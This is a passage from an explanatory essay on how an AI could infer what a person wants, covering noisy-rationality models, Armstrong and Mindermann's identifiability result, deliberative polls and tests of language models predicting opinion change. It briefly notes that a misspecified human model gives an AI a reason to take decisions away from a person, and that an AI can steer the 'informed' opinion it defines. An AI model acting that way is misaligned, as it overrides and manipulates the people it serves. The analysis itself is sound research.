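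What the robot should conclude from one of each therefore depends, as Lazarski and Fisac point out, on her entire policy, which covers what she would do with every value of θ. The robot uses Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The middle term is the chance that this person would have acted this way if her preferences had been θ. For every value of θ except the real one, this is a counterfactual choice claim. It is unusually hard to test because nobody can randomly assign people a taste for paperclips the way a company can randomly assign them a letter about pensions. The robot has to get these chances from a general model of how people act on their preferences.

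### What one cup of tea shows

The usual model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people tend to choose what they value more, and more reliably when the difference in value is large. It uses the formula McFadden used for commuters, with each option's value multiplied by a rationality parameter, β. If β is 0, people choose at random. As β grows, they come closer to always choosing the option they value most.

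Suppose Fred prefers either tea or coffee, the two drinks differ in value to him by 1, and the robot thinks both preferences are equally likely. Fred chooses tea. If β is 1, the chance that a tea-lover would have done this is

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73

and the chance that a coffee-lover would have done it is 0.27. Since the prior odds were even, the robot is now 73 per cent confident that Fred prefers tea. If β is 3, the two chances are 0.95 and 0.05, and the robot is 95 per cent confident. Fred did the same thing in both cases. The robot's confidence differs only because of what it assumes he would have done if he had preferred coffee.

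Each further cup of tea Fred chooses multiplies the odds that he prefers tea by e^β. Even with β at 1, ten cups in a row make those odds about 22,000 to 1. That confidence is reasonable if Fred's mistakes are random. But if the tea is nearest the door and Fred takes whatever he reaches first, the robot will become almost certain of a preference he may not have. More data makes this kind of systematic error worse, because the model treats each repetition as new evidence of what he wants.

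Fred's choices between the two drinks don't reveal β either. If he picks tea 73 per cent of the time, he may value it 1 unit more than the other drink and have a β of 1, or value it a third of a unit more and have a β of 3. This ambiguity is fairly harmless if only Fred's wishes are involved. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot using this model with the wrong β will still rank his courses of action correctly, given enough data. But it could misjudge how strongly he feels, which matters if it has to weigh his wishes against someone else's.

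In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot served the human best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality rather than perfect rationality. A robot learns nothing from people's choices if it assumes they are random, but if it assumes perfect rationality, it can't tell apart the many sets of preferences that would all lead to the same best action.

Later versions of the game loosen its assumptions about the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to solve the game without requiring the human to be rational. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot must infer both the human's preferences and how limited her rationality is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026)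 lets her preferences change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the model doesn't cover an assistant that changes what she wants.

Letting the robot learn how rational people are creates a new difficulty. Suppose it thinks Fred's β is equally likely to be 1 or −1, where −1 means that he tends to choose what he likes less. Then it will be exactly 50 per cent confident that he prefers tea, whether he chooses tea once or a thousand times.

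### Three Freds who always act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They assume the AI knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. They then model the person as a reward function, which describes what he wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all his reasoning and biases. The AI has to infer both from the behaviour.

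Imagine a complete list of what Fred would do. He has tea at breakfast, tea if the price doubles, coffee if the tea has run out, and so on through every circumstance that could arise. At least three different Freds fit this list:

- A rational tea-lover, who always does what he wants most.
- A perverse coffee-lover, who always does what he wants least.
- A man with no preferences at all, who has a habit for every situation.

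To prove this, suppose each action on the list scores 1 and every other action scores 0. Someone who always picks the highest score will do everything on the list. If each 1 is changed to −1, someone who always picks the lowest score will do the same. The man of habit does it without any scores. All three behave identically in every situation, so no experiment or hypothetical question can distinguish them. Since a habit can accompany any wants, every possible set of wants fits Fred's behaviour.

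Asking Fred what he wants doesn't help, because his answer is another action already on the list. The perverse coffee-lover will say he loves tea. Even Molina's God, who knows what everyone would freely do in every situation, could not infer what they want from that knowledge alone.

Other ambiguities in this kind of inference are less serious. Doubling every score doesn't affect Fred's choices. If he has only ever chosen between tea and water, the AI can learn more by offering him coffee. More offers can't resolve the ambiguity above, because the AI already knows how he would respond to every offer.

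The differences between the three Freds don't affect prediction, since the AI correctly expects each of them to choose tea. They matter once the AI acts for Fred, because it should bring tea to the tea-lover and coffee to the perverse coffee-lover, and need not bring the man of habit anything. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly the AI could serve him. Whatever the AI does, there is some set of wants, consistent with everything Fred would do, under which it falls short of the best it could do for him by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

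### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The obvious reply is that nobody believes in the perverse coffee-lover. Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this reply using a standard measure of a thing's simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation of Fred's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate the whole list, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does. Each of the three Freds is that program plus a line or two of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

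An explanation that most people would find reasonable is probably longer. It might say that Fred likes tea, wants to sleep well, is too easily tempted by the smell of coffee, and forgets how badly he slept last time. A complete version has to include how strongly each weakness affects him in each situation. It also has to classify some of his behaviour as weakness, and two people who agreed about everything Fred would do could still disagree about that classification. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation is longer, but they do not prove it.

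They do have a proof that would be enough by itself. Any reasonable explanation can be reversed in both parts, so that Fred wants the opposite of everything and plans to get as little of what he wants as possible. The reversal adds only a few symbols to the program, so however simple the right explanation is, there is another of about the same length in which Fred's wants are exactly opposite. The proof assumes an ordinary programming language, since someone could design a strange one in which their favourite explanation was very short. Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

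Looking inside Fred's head might help the AI infer what he wants, but only if it already knew what his brain activity represented. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. An observer who knew which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner could use it to help decide between these explanations.

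In practice, we would watch Alice in a game where she knew Bob's cards. If she folded a winning hand, we would conclude that she wanted him to win. This is a sensible use of evidence about other circumstances, but it works only because we already assume that Alice isn't perverse.

### Assumptions that do help

People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a mistake. Some are very modest. If the robot assumes Fred's β is above zero, meaning he does better than chance by his own standards, it can rule out the perverse coffee-lover. If it also assumes his regular choices usually reflect a preference, it can set aside the man of habit.

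These assumptions are enough for tea, but not for cases where reasonable people disagree about what is a mistake. Someone who has smoked for thirty years may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. An AI could predict every packet he will ever buy and still not know whether to order him more. It could also assume that what he says he regrets was a mistake, but people sometimes express regret because others expect it. Or it could assume that his choices best reflect what he wants when he is calm and the choice is simple. Both assumptions are plausible, but they may lead to different conclusions about the same smoker.

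A wrong assumption can also give the AI a reason to interfere. If it decides that most of Fred's choices are mistakes, it will calculate that it serves him better by taking decisions away from him. The same issue arises in the off-switch game, where a human's attempt to turn a machine off is evidence about what she wants only if she is rational enough.

Learning people's biases from data would be better than assuming them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to do this using demonstrations from several similar tasks, and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

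### What if the model of the human is slightly wrong?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so a usable method has to tolerate small errors. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper gives mostly discouraging results. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error. Noisy rationality tolerates a wrong β, but it and the other standard models can fail if the robot is wrong about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to.

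Skalse and Abate then worked out how large the resulting mistakes could be in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the gap between real and inferred preferences on a scale from 0, where the two rank every course of action the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated preferences are about 0.5 apart. An error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a gap of about 0.5.

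In a version of their explanation, Fred can walk straight home or stop at a café first. On the plain account of what he wants, the café is worth 1 to him and he doesn't mind the walk. On the extreme account, the café is worth 901 and the walk afterwards is so unpleasant that it is worth −1,000 to him.

| Weight Fred gives to the next step | Value of the café stop, plain account | Value of the café stop, extreme account |
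|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 901 − 900 = 1 |
| 91% | 1 | 901 − 910 = −9 |

A robot that assumes a weight of 90 per cent treats the two accounts as interchangeable. But if the real weight is 91 per cent, one implies that Fred should stop at the café and the other that he should avoid it.

But the extreme account is bizarre, and any sensible robot would consider it very unlikely from the start. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, and that restricting the preferences a robot considers might avoid some of these failures. The remaining preferences would have to include Fred's real ones, which is easier to ensure for his route home than for his life as a whole.

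Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred preferences, but only by constructing a human whose behaviour is distorted at exactly the actions the robot happened to see. For better-behaved humans, they prove a limit:

average squared error in preferences ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average gap between how the person acts and how the robot's model predicts they act. The number c is larger when different preferences lead to more clearly different behaviour. If the limit holds, halving the gap halves the largest possible error. The limit requires, roughly, that as a preference gets stronger, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, even though it sounds natural.

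The researchers also ran experiments with simulated people who overvalued immediate rewards or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. Another experiment used recordings of ten real people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot that assumed they were near-perfect pilots would misjudge where they were trying to land. The robot's estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model more like the real players, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a very large error in the estimate.

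That is encouraging for narrow tasks, but the robot already knew that the players wanted to land on a pad and only had to infer one number, the pad's location. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of preferences fits the data best, which rules out the unlimited ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They add that the measure of error can mislead, because two sets of weak preferences can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders.

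### Do language models infer the value behind a choice?

Language models usually generalise from examples of what someone chose, in ways shaped by their training, rather than applying Bayes' rule to an explicit list of possible preferences. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how models generalise from such examples.

The researchers give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient values good explanations or that the patient likes family doctors. To test which kind of conclusion a model draws, they invented users whose choices between AI tools always paired a value with a superficial feature. For example, a user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model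 then had to predict whether the user would choose a fair, formal tool or a harm-avoiding, informal one.

Across more than 100,000 answers, nine models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for picking at random. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate, at 40 per cent, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones on average. Asking the models to reason first lowered the average to 25 per cent.

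This figure is not an error rate, because the users were fictional and their choices fitted both explanations perfectly. The examples alone could not show which explanation was right, which is also why raising their number from 5 to 40 made no difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based answer isn't always the reasonable one. The people who checked the materials did different tasks, so there is no human score to compare the figure with.

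The average rose only to 33 per cent when the researchers told the models to follow the underlying value, which is more worrying because the instruction removed most of the ambiguity about what they were supposed to do. The models did well when told which values the options represented, which suggests that they had trouble working out the value from the pattern of choices. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may do better. But the original examples support both explanations equally, so to choose between them, even a better model would have to see different examples, ask the user, or assume that people care more about values than about writing style.

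### Is there a rational agent inside?

So far, the difficulty has been in finding out what Fred wants. Some economists doubt that there is always something to find.

Economists traditionally treated choices as revealing preferences. After psychologists showed how easily framing changes people's choices, many economists tried to correct for these effects and recover the underlying preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this programme in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

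Suppose Fred takes cake from a cafeteria display if the cake comes first, and fruit if the fruit does. An economist who wants to correct his mistake has to say which choice was the mistake. Infante and colleagues imagine someone with unlimited attention, memory, reasoning power and self-control, and argue that even this person might feel more like cake on seeing it first. The rules of good reasoning don't forbid a desire for cake that depends on where the cake is. If they are right, the AI's problem with Fred is worse than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because many sets of wants fit his behaviour and possibly none of them is his.

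The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. They can treat preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, and discount that evidence when a preference rests on a mistake. Suppose Fred is allergic to nuts and chooses the cake because he wrongly thinks it contains none. We can call this choice a bad guide to what would benefit him without supposing that a perfectly rational Fred inside him wanted the fruit.

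Hausman's reply works well when a choice depends on a false belief, because the facts show what to correct. It helps less when Fred's choice depends on the order of the display, because he has no false belief to correct. It also changes the question from what Fred wants to what would benefit him, and the two may differ.

### Learning from people whom the frame does not move

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck offer a more practical approach in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020). They start with people who choose the same thing however the options are presented, and assume that these choices show what those people prefer.

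Suppose an employer enrols half its workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, and asks the other half to sign up. Ninety per cent end up in the plan when enrolment is automatic, and 50 per cent when they have to sign up. If automatic enrolment never drives away someone who would otherwise have signed up, there are three groups:

- 50 per cent would be in the plan either way.
- 10 per cent would stay out either way.
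- 40 per cent would go along with whatever the employer arranged.

Of the 60 per cent who choose consistently, five in six prefer to be in the plan. The employer can reach this result without deciding which way of presenting the choice is neutral.

The preferences of the other 40 per cent are harder to determine. Depending on what they prefer, anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent of all workers might want the plan. If they are like the consistent workers, the figure is 83 per cent. But they may differ, for example because they are younger or have less money to spare. Goldin and Reck therefore study how workers' preferences are related to how easily they are swayed. One way to account for differences between the groups is to give more weight to consistent workers who resemble the easily swayed ones in age and income. This still assumes that, among workers of the same age and income, being easily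 swayed is unrelated to wanting a pension.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the method, because a worker who always chose what they wanted least would also choose consistently. Instead of assuming that people are rational, the method assumes that their consistent choices don't go against what they want. This assumption is weaker, and few people would dispute it.

If Fred signed up himself, he belongs to the group who would be in the plan whatever the default, and an AI can reasonably conclude that he wants it. If his employer enrolled him and he did nothing, there is a 56 per cent chance (50 out of 90) that he belongs to that group. Otherwise he is someone who goes along with the default. For such people, Goldin and Reck's method estimates a preference from what similar people chose, while Infante and colleagues would doubt that there is a preference to estimate.

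## Do people who learn more or think longer change their choices in predictable ways?

An employer who wanted to know what its easily swayed workers prefer could give them the figures for the pension plan, let them talk it over for a few days and ask again. The workers would then know more and have thought longer, though their answers would not show what they would choose after fifty years of moral growth. Researchers have run many experiments like this. Some give people only information or time to think, while others also have them discuss the question together.

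### A weekend in Dallas

In a Deliberative Poll, researchers ask a random sample of the public for their opinions, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together to question experts and talk in small groups, and then ask the same questions again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Its goal, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), is to find out what the public would think if people had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Researchers test this counterfactual by giving a sample of the public that time and those resources.

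The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report how they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions over the same period without the briefing or the discussions. Some of the largest changes were these:

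| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn child a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

On 26 of the proposals, the two parties had started out strongly opposed. Their average ratings moved closer together on 22 of these, while the control group hardly changed. Fishkin and his co-authors had predicted this because they thought most partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments. But they also describe two well-supported theories that predicted the opposite. In one, partisans accept arguments for their own side and find fault with the rest, and in the other, discussion pushes groups towards extremes. A forecaster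 who had read all this research could easily have predicted the wrong direction.

Knowing that the parties would converge also doesn't show which of them would move. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) scores answers to the 26 proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average participant moved 1.17 points to the left on immigration and 1.00 on foreign policy, but 0.53 to the right on the economy. An AI could not have predicted these results from a general rule that informed people are more left-wing or more right-wing.

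Most of the movement did not last. By July 2020, the shift on immigration had shrunk from 1.17 points to 0.34, and the shift on the economy had nearly disappeared. Compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions seem to disappear entirely. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a public consultation needs people's views while the arguments are fresh, and that memories fade. This is a fair defence of the poll, but it means that anyone predicting what Fred would have thought after such a weekend has to specify how long after. His view on the Sunday, with the arguments fresh in his mind, could differ from his view the following July, when he no longer remembers them.

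The weekend also changed more than people's knowledge. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls that tested the parts of the process separately. In those polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Fred might therefore choose differently after a weekend of discussion than if he had only read the briefing.

### Who moved?

Party averages can hide a great deal of movement among individuals. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied this in two large online Deliberative Polls about technology policy. They used a rank correlation called τ (tau), which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else. If τ is known, the chance that two randomly chosen people stay in the same order on a question is

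(1 + τ) / 2

In the 2022 poll of 6,342 participants in 32 countries, the median τ was 0.248 for those who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group. So two people stayed in the same order about 62 per cent of the time after deliberating, and about 65 per cent after only answering the survey twice. In the 2023 poll, the figures were 66 and 69 per cent.

Deliberation changed people's positions relative to one another on nearly every question, but only slightly more than asking them again. Most of this change would have happened anyway, because people answer surveys inconsistently. That makes it hard to predict how a particular person would respond to deliberation, even when the average response is clear.

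### Estimating informed opinions without informing anyone

A weekend for 526 people is expensive, and some political scientists estimate informed opinions from ordinary surveys instead. Larry Bartels applied this method to presidential elections in 1996, and Scott Althaus applied it to policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* describes the kind of survey it needs, which combines a quiz on political facts, questions about policy, and questions about income, gender, party and so on. The researcher then estimates how opinions vary with knowledge among people of the same background:

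P = f(a + bK + cX + dKX)

P is the probability that a person supports a policy, K is their quiz score, X stands for their background, and f turns the total into a probability. The last term matters because knowledge may change support in different directions for, for example, rich and poor people. Finally, the researcher gives everyone the top quiz score, keeps their backgrounds the same, and recalculates P.

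Suppose that among men with Fred's income and party, 30 per cent of those with low scores support a fuel tax and 50 per cent of those with high scores do. If Fred has a low score, the method raises his probability of supporting the tax from 30 to 50 per cent. Bartels applied the method to six presidential elections and found that being fully informed would have changed the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate by about ten percentage points. Many of these changes cancelled out, but he estimated that incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

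These estimates come from comparing different people, so they have the weakness of all evidence at Pearl's first level. The well-informed men may have taken an interest in politics because of their upbringing or temperament, which could also have shaped their views on fuel taxes, so teaching Fred the same facts might not give him the same opinions. The quiz may also test the wrong facts, since a man could know the number of senators and still be wrong about foreign aid. Gilens (2005), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used surveys and randomised experiments to show that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much the government spends on foreign aid, affect people's political views. Measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this effect.

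Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the statistical estimates with deliberative polling results for the same respondents and found them broadly similar. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' stated preferences, and that many of these effects cancel out across the public but substantial shifts remain on a significant minority of issues.

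This agreement makes it less likely that the results come from a flaw in either method, because the methods have different flaws. In the statistical method, what looks like an effect of knowledge may be some other difference between people, while a Deliberative Poll changes people's company and surroundings along with their knowledge. However, similar estimates for the public don't show that the two methods would give similar results for Fred. The statistical method gives him the same probability as every other man with his answers to the background questions.

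### Letting people correct their own choices

People can also revise their choices without learning anything new about the options, if they notice that they have broken a rule they accept. One such rule, called independence, applies when gambles are mixed with another outcome. Suppose Fred prefers bet A to bet B. Somebody then offers him a coin flip where he gets the bet of his choice on heads and $5 on tails. According to the rule, he should still pick A, because tails gives him the same $5 whichever bet he picks.

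Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of this kind they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. The participants then chose between gambles. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, the researchers pointed this out and let them change the choices, the rule or neither.

Of the 110 people in the laboratory, 60 per cent selected all six standard rules, according to the appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes*. The list also contained six control rules that recommended the reverse, and 64.5 per cent of people selected none of these. On average, about 84 per cent of people selected each standard rule and about 11 per cent selected each control rule, so people weren't simply agreeing with anything that sounded official. Many people then revised their choices to fit the rules.

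Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used a similar method in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020). They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments for retirement, showed them where their choices were inconsistent, and let them reconsider. The revised choices followed nearly all the rules more closely and were, on average, less cautious. The shift toward less caution is more useful for prediction, because a rule only requires that two choices fit together. Fred could satisfy it by changing either one, and an AI could not predict which from the rule alone.

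Such experiments may put pressure on people to conform. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the existing designs as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". People who hear that their choice conflicts with a rule they have just approved may change it because they think the researcher wants them to. Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study supports this concern, since most students kept breaking the independence rule after reading arguments on both sides. Still, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could have dropped the rule instead, so those who preferred to change their choices gave some evidence of what they want as well as what they would choose.

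### Asking people to think harder

Reflection seems to change people's choices much less when nobody points out a conflict. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers and other academics on moral puzzles. One puzzle was about a disease, and its outcomes were described either as lives saved or as deaths. In others, which were shown in different orders, participants judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley.

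The wording and the order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case. This did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

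The delay was short, and a philosopher who spent a month on the disease puzzle might do better, though years of training, which are also a form of long reflection, had not helped. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) found something similar in decisions where good evidence conflicted with hearsay. More reflective people looked for more information, but this was not associated with different decisions.

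The philosophers probably differed from the students because the students had both of their conflicting choices in front of them, while a philosopher who reads only that 200 people will be saved has no other answer to compare. So "if Fred had thought about it longer" doesn't specify the circumstances well enough. An AI has much better grounds for predicting what Fred would do if shown that two of his choices conflict than what he would do after another hour of thinking about just one of them by himself.

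### Who else is in the room

In a Deliberative Poll, organisers randomly assign people to small groups, and what each group hears depends on who is in it. Goyal and colleagues studied this in an online event with 617 participants in 116 groups, linked to 38 American colleges. A language model scored each statement in the transcripts 0 if it opposed the proposal under discussion, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported the proposal. When a group's average statement was half a point more supportive, the group's opinion shifted by about 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10, after allowing for its starting opinion. Even participants who said nothing on the topic shifted by about 0.6 points more. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions well.

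Some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in line with their new views, so these figures could overstate the influence of the discussion. But wider research also suggests that the people someone talks with affect their views. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, which split about evenly on whether deliberation increases polarisation.

People now talk to AI as well as to each other, and how much it influences them depends on which AI they use. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but to different degrees. Tailoring the argument to the listener may add little, since Argyle (2025) found no evidence that customised messages or interactive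 conversations were much more persuasive than one generic message.

Conversation may be better at weakening views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which chatbots tried to do one or the other. They reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could increase it. An AI might therefore correctly predict that a good argument would make someone less sure of their view, but not know what they would then choose.

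If an AI defines Fred's informed opinion as the one he would reach after talking to it, the AI has some control over that opinion because it chooses the arguments. Balanced briefings and competing experts reduce this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as balanced.

### Can language models predict the change?

If models could forecast the results of Deliberative Polls, that would be some evidence that they can work out what people would think under better conditions. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested five models on America in One Room. Each model was told to answer as a participant with a given age, party, income and ten other characteristics, then again after reading balanced briefing material. Five of the questions asked about supporters of the opposing party. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 10, where a minus sign means less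 hostility.

| Who answered | Change |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

One model became more hostile, one hardly changed, and three changed in the same direction as the real participants but five to seven times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the real participants also spent a weekend together. Wali and Tayyab also gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini articles about pasta, gardening and chess instead of the briefing. Both models' answers became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in real people. Much of the change in the models' answers evidently had nothing to do with political arguments.

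Newer models have done poorly too. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used six models, including GPT-6-sol and DeepSeek-V4.1, to simulate a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They based 498 simulated citizens on the survey records of real people. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0 per cent at first, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 per cent at the end. Support among the simulated citizens started between 29 and 89 per cent, depending on the model, and ended between 31 and 49 per cent. All six models therefore predicted the wrong majority, even though each could state the real outcome when asked directly.

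Jang and colleagues also ran the simulation with each citizen talking only to itself. The final figures were within 9 points of those from the group discussions, so hearing other people's arguments caused little of the change. In separate Korean policy debates, repeating a simulated citizen's starting position in the prompt sharply reduced how often it changed sides. How much a simulated person changes their mind may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the person being simulated. This may help explain why *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), which gave its simulated people stable personas, found that deliberation seldom changed their initial preferences.

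Language models can overstate how often discussion leads people to agree, even when the simulation starts from real people's answers. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave each simulated person the answer a real person had given before a group discussion of a logic puzzle. The simulated groups reached full agreement more often than the real ones, by 34 to 44 percentage points.

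These studies compare groups. Jang and colleagues could not check individuals because the organisers released individual records only from the first survey. The closest test of individual predictions uses single arguments rather than deliberation. On ChangeMyView, an online forum, people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the writer's view and one that had not. Eight models, playing the part of the writer, judged each reply separately. They were right 54 to 59 per cent of the time, with GPT-5.5 doing best, where chance would give 50 per cent.

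Some of the errors may come from the data rather than the models, since a writer might never have read a reply that failed to persuade them. The models also had no information about the writers beyond their posts. But some errors were systematic. The models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas real people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material. A model with this bias would be especially bad at predicting what Fred would think after hearing something he had never considered.

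### From one weekend to fifty years

An AI has reasonable grounds to predict how some small improvements in a person's knowledge or reasoning would change his choices. If Fred is wrong about the foreign-aid budget, researchers can give the correct figure to a random half of a group of similar people and measure the effect on their choices. If two of his choices break a rule he accepts, there is a fair chance he would revise one of them. The evidence mostly supports a probability based on people like Fred. If he is available and the choice can wait, the AI can improve on that estimate by telling him the fact or showing him the conflict.

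The voters in Dallas started at 4.34 on immigration and moved 1.17 points to the left in one weekend, but most of that change had disappeared within ten months. These results also can't be extrapolated over fifty years, because at that rate the voters would reach the liberal end of the scale in less than four weekends.

An AI could make long forecasts more easily if enough discussion brought everyone to the same view, because it wouldn't need to predict how each person got there. The online polls give little support for this. In 2022, the spread of opinions narrowed after deliberation on 43 of the 71 questions and widened on the other 28. In the control group, it widened on only two. In 2023, it narrowed after deliberation on 40 of 44 questions. More discussion might bring people together on some questions and divide them further on others, and a few days of discussion can't show which differences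 would eventually disappear.

Over a weekend, the organisers also decide whom Fred talks to. Over fifty years he would choose his own friends and reading, partly based on opinions he already held, so a chance conversation in the first year could affect what he heard in the tenth. To predict his final view, an AI would have to predict whom he would seek out at each stage and what they would persuade him of. The models tested on ChangeMyView did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a single reply would change someone's mind.

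## Could anyone know what an ideally informed version of a person would choose?

Philosophers who ask what a wiser Fred would choose often suppose that he already has all the relevant facts and ask what he would want, without tracing whom he would meet over the fifty years or what those people would persuade him of. Many of them use the answer to define what is good for him.

The idea is attractive because people often want things that turn out badly for them and overlook things they would enjoy. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Someone else would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want to. What each person would want if they knew what they were getting seems a better guide than what they want now.

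### Four accounts of the informed self

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of this idea in *The Methods of Ethics*, in which what is desirable for a person is what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. To know this, a predictor would have to know how each option would turn out, how it would feel to the person, and what they would want once they had foreseen both.

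In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted desires as rational if they survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at suitable moments. He limited these facts to those available from the science of the day and public evidence, which makes his account the easiest to test. Researchers could repeatedly take a smoker through the known facts about smoking and see whether he still wanted to smoke. Don Loeb objected that what is good for someone shouldn't depend on how much scientists know in that person's lifetime.

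In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton turned the informed self into an adviser. On his account, Fred's good is what a fully informed Fred, who makes no errors of reasoning, would want the actual Fred to want. The predictor therefore has to know what the informed Fred would want for the actual Fred.

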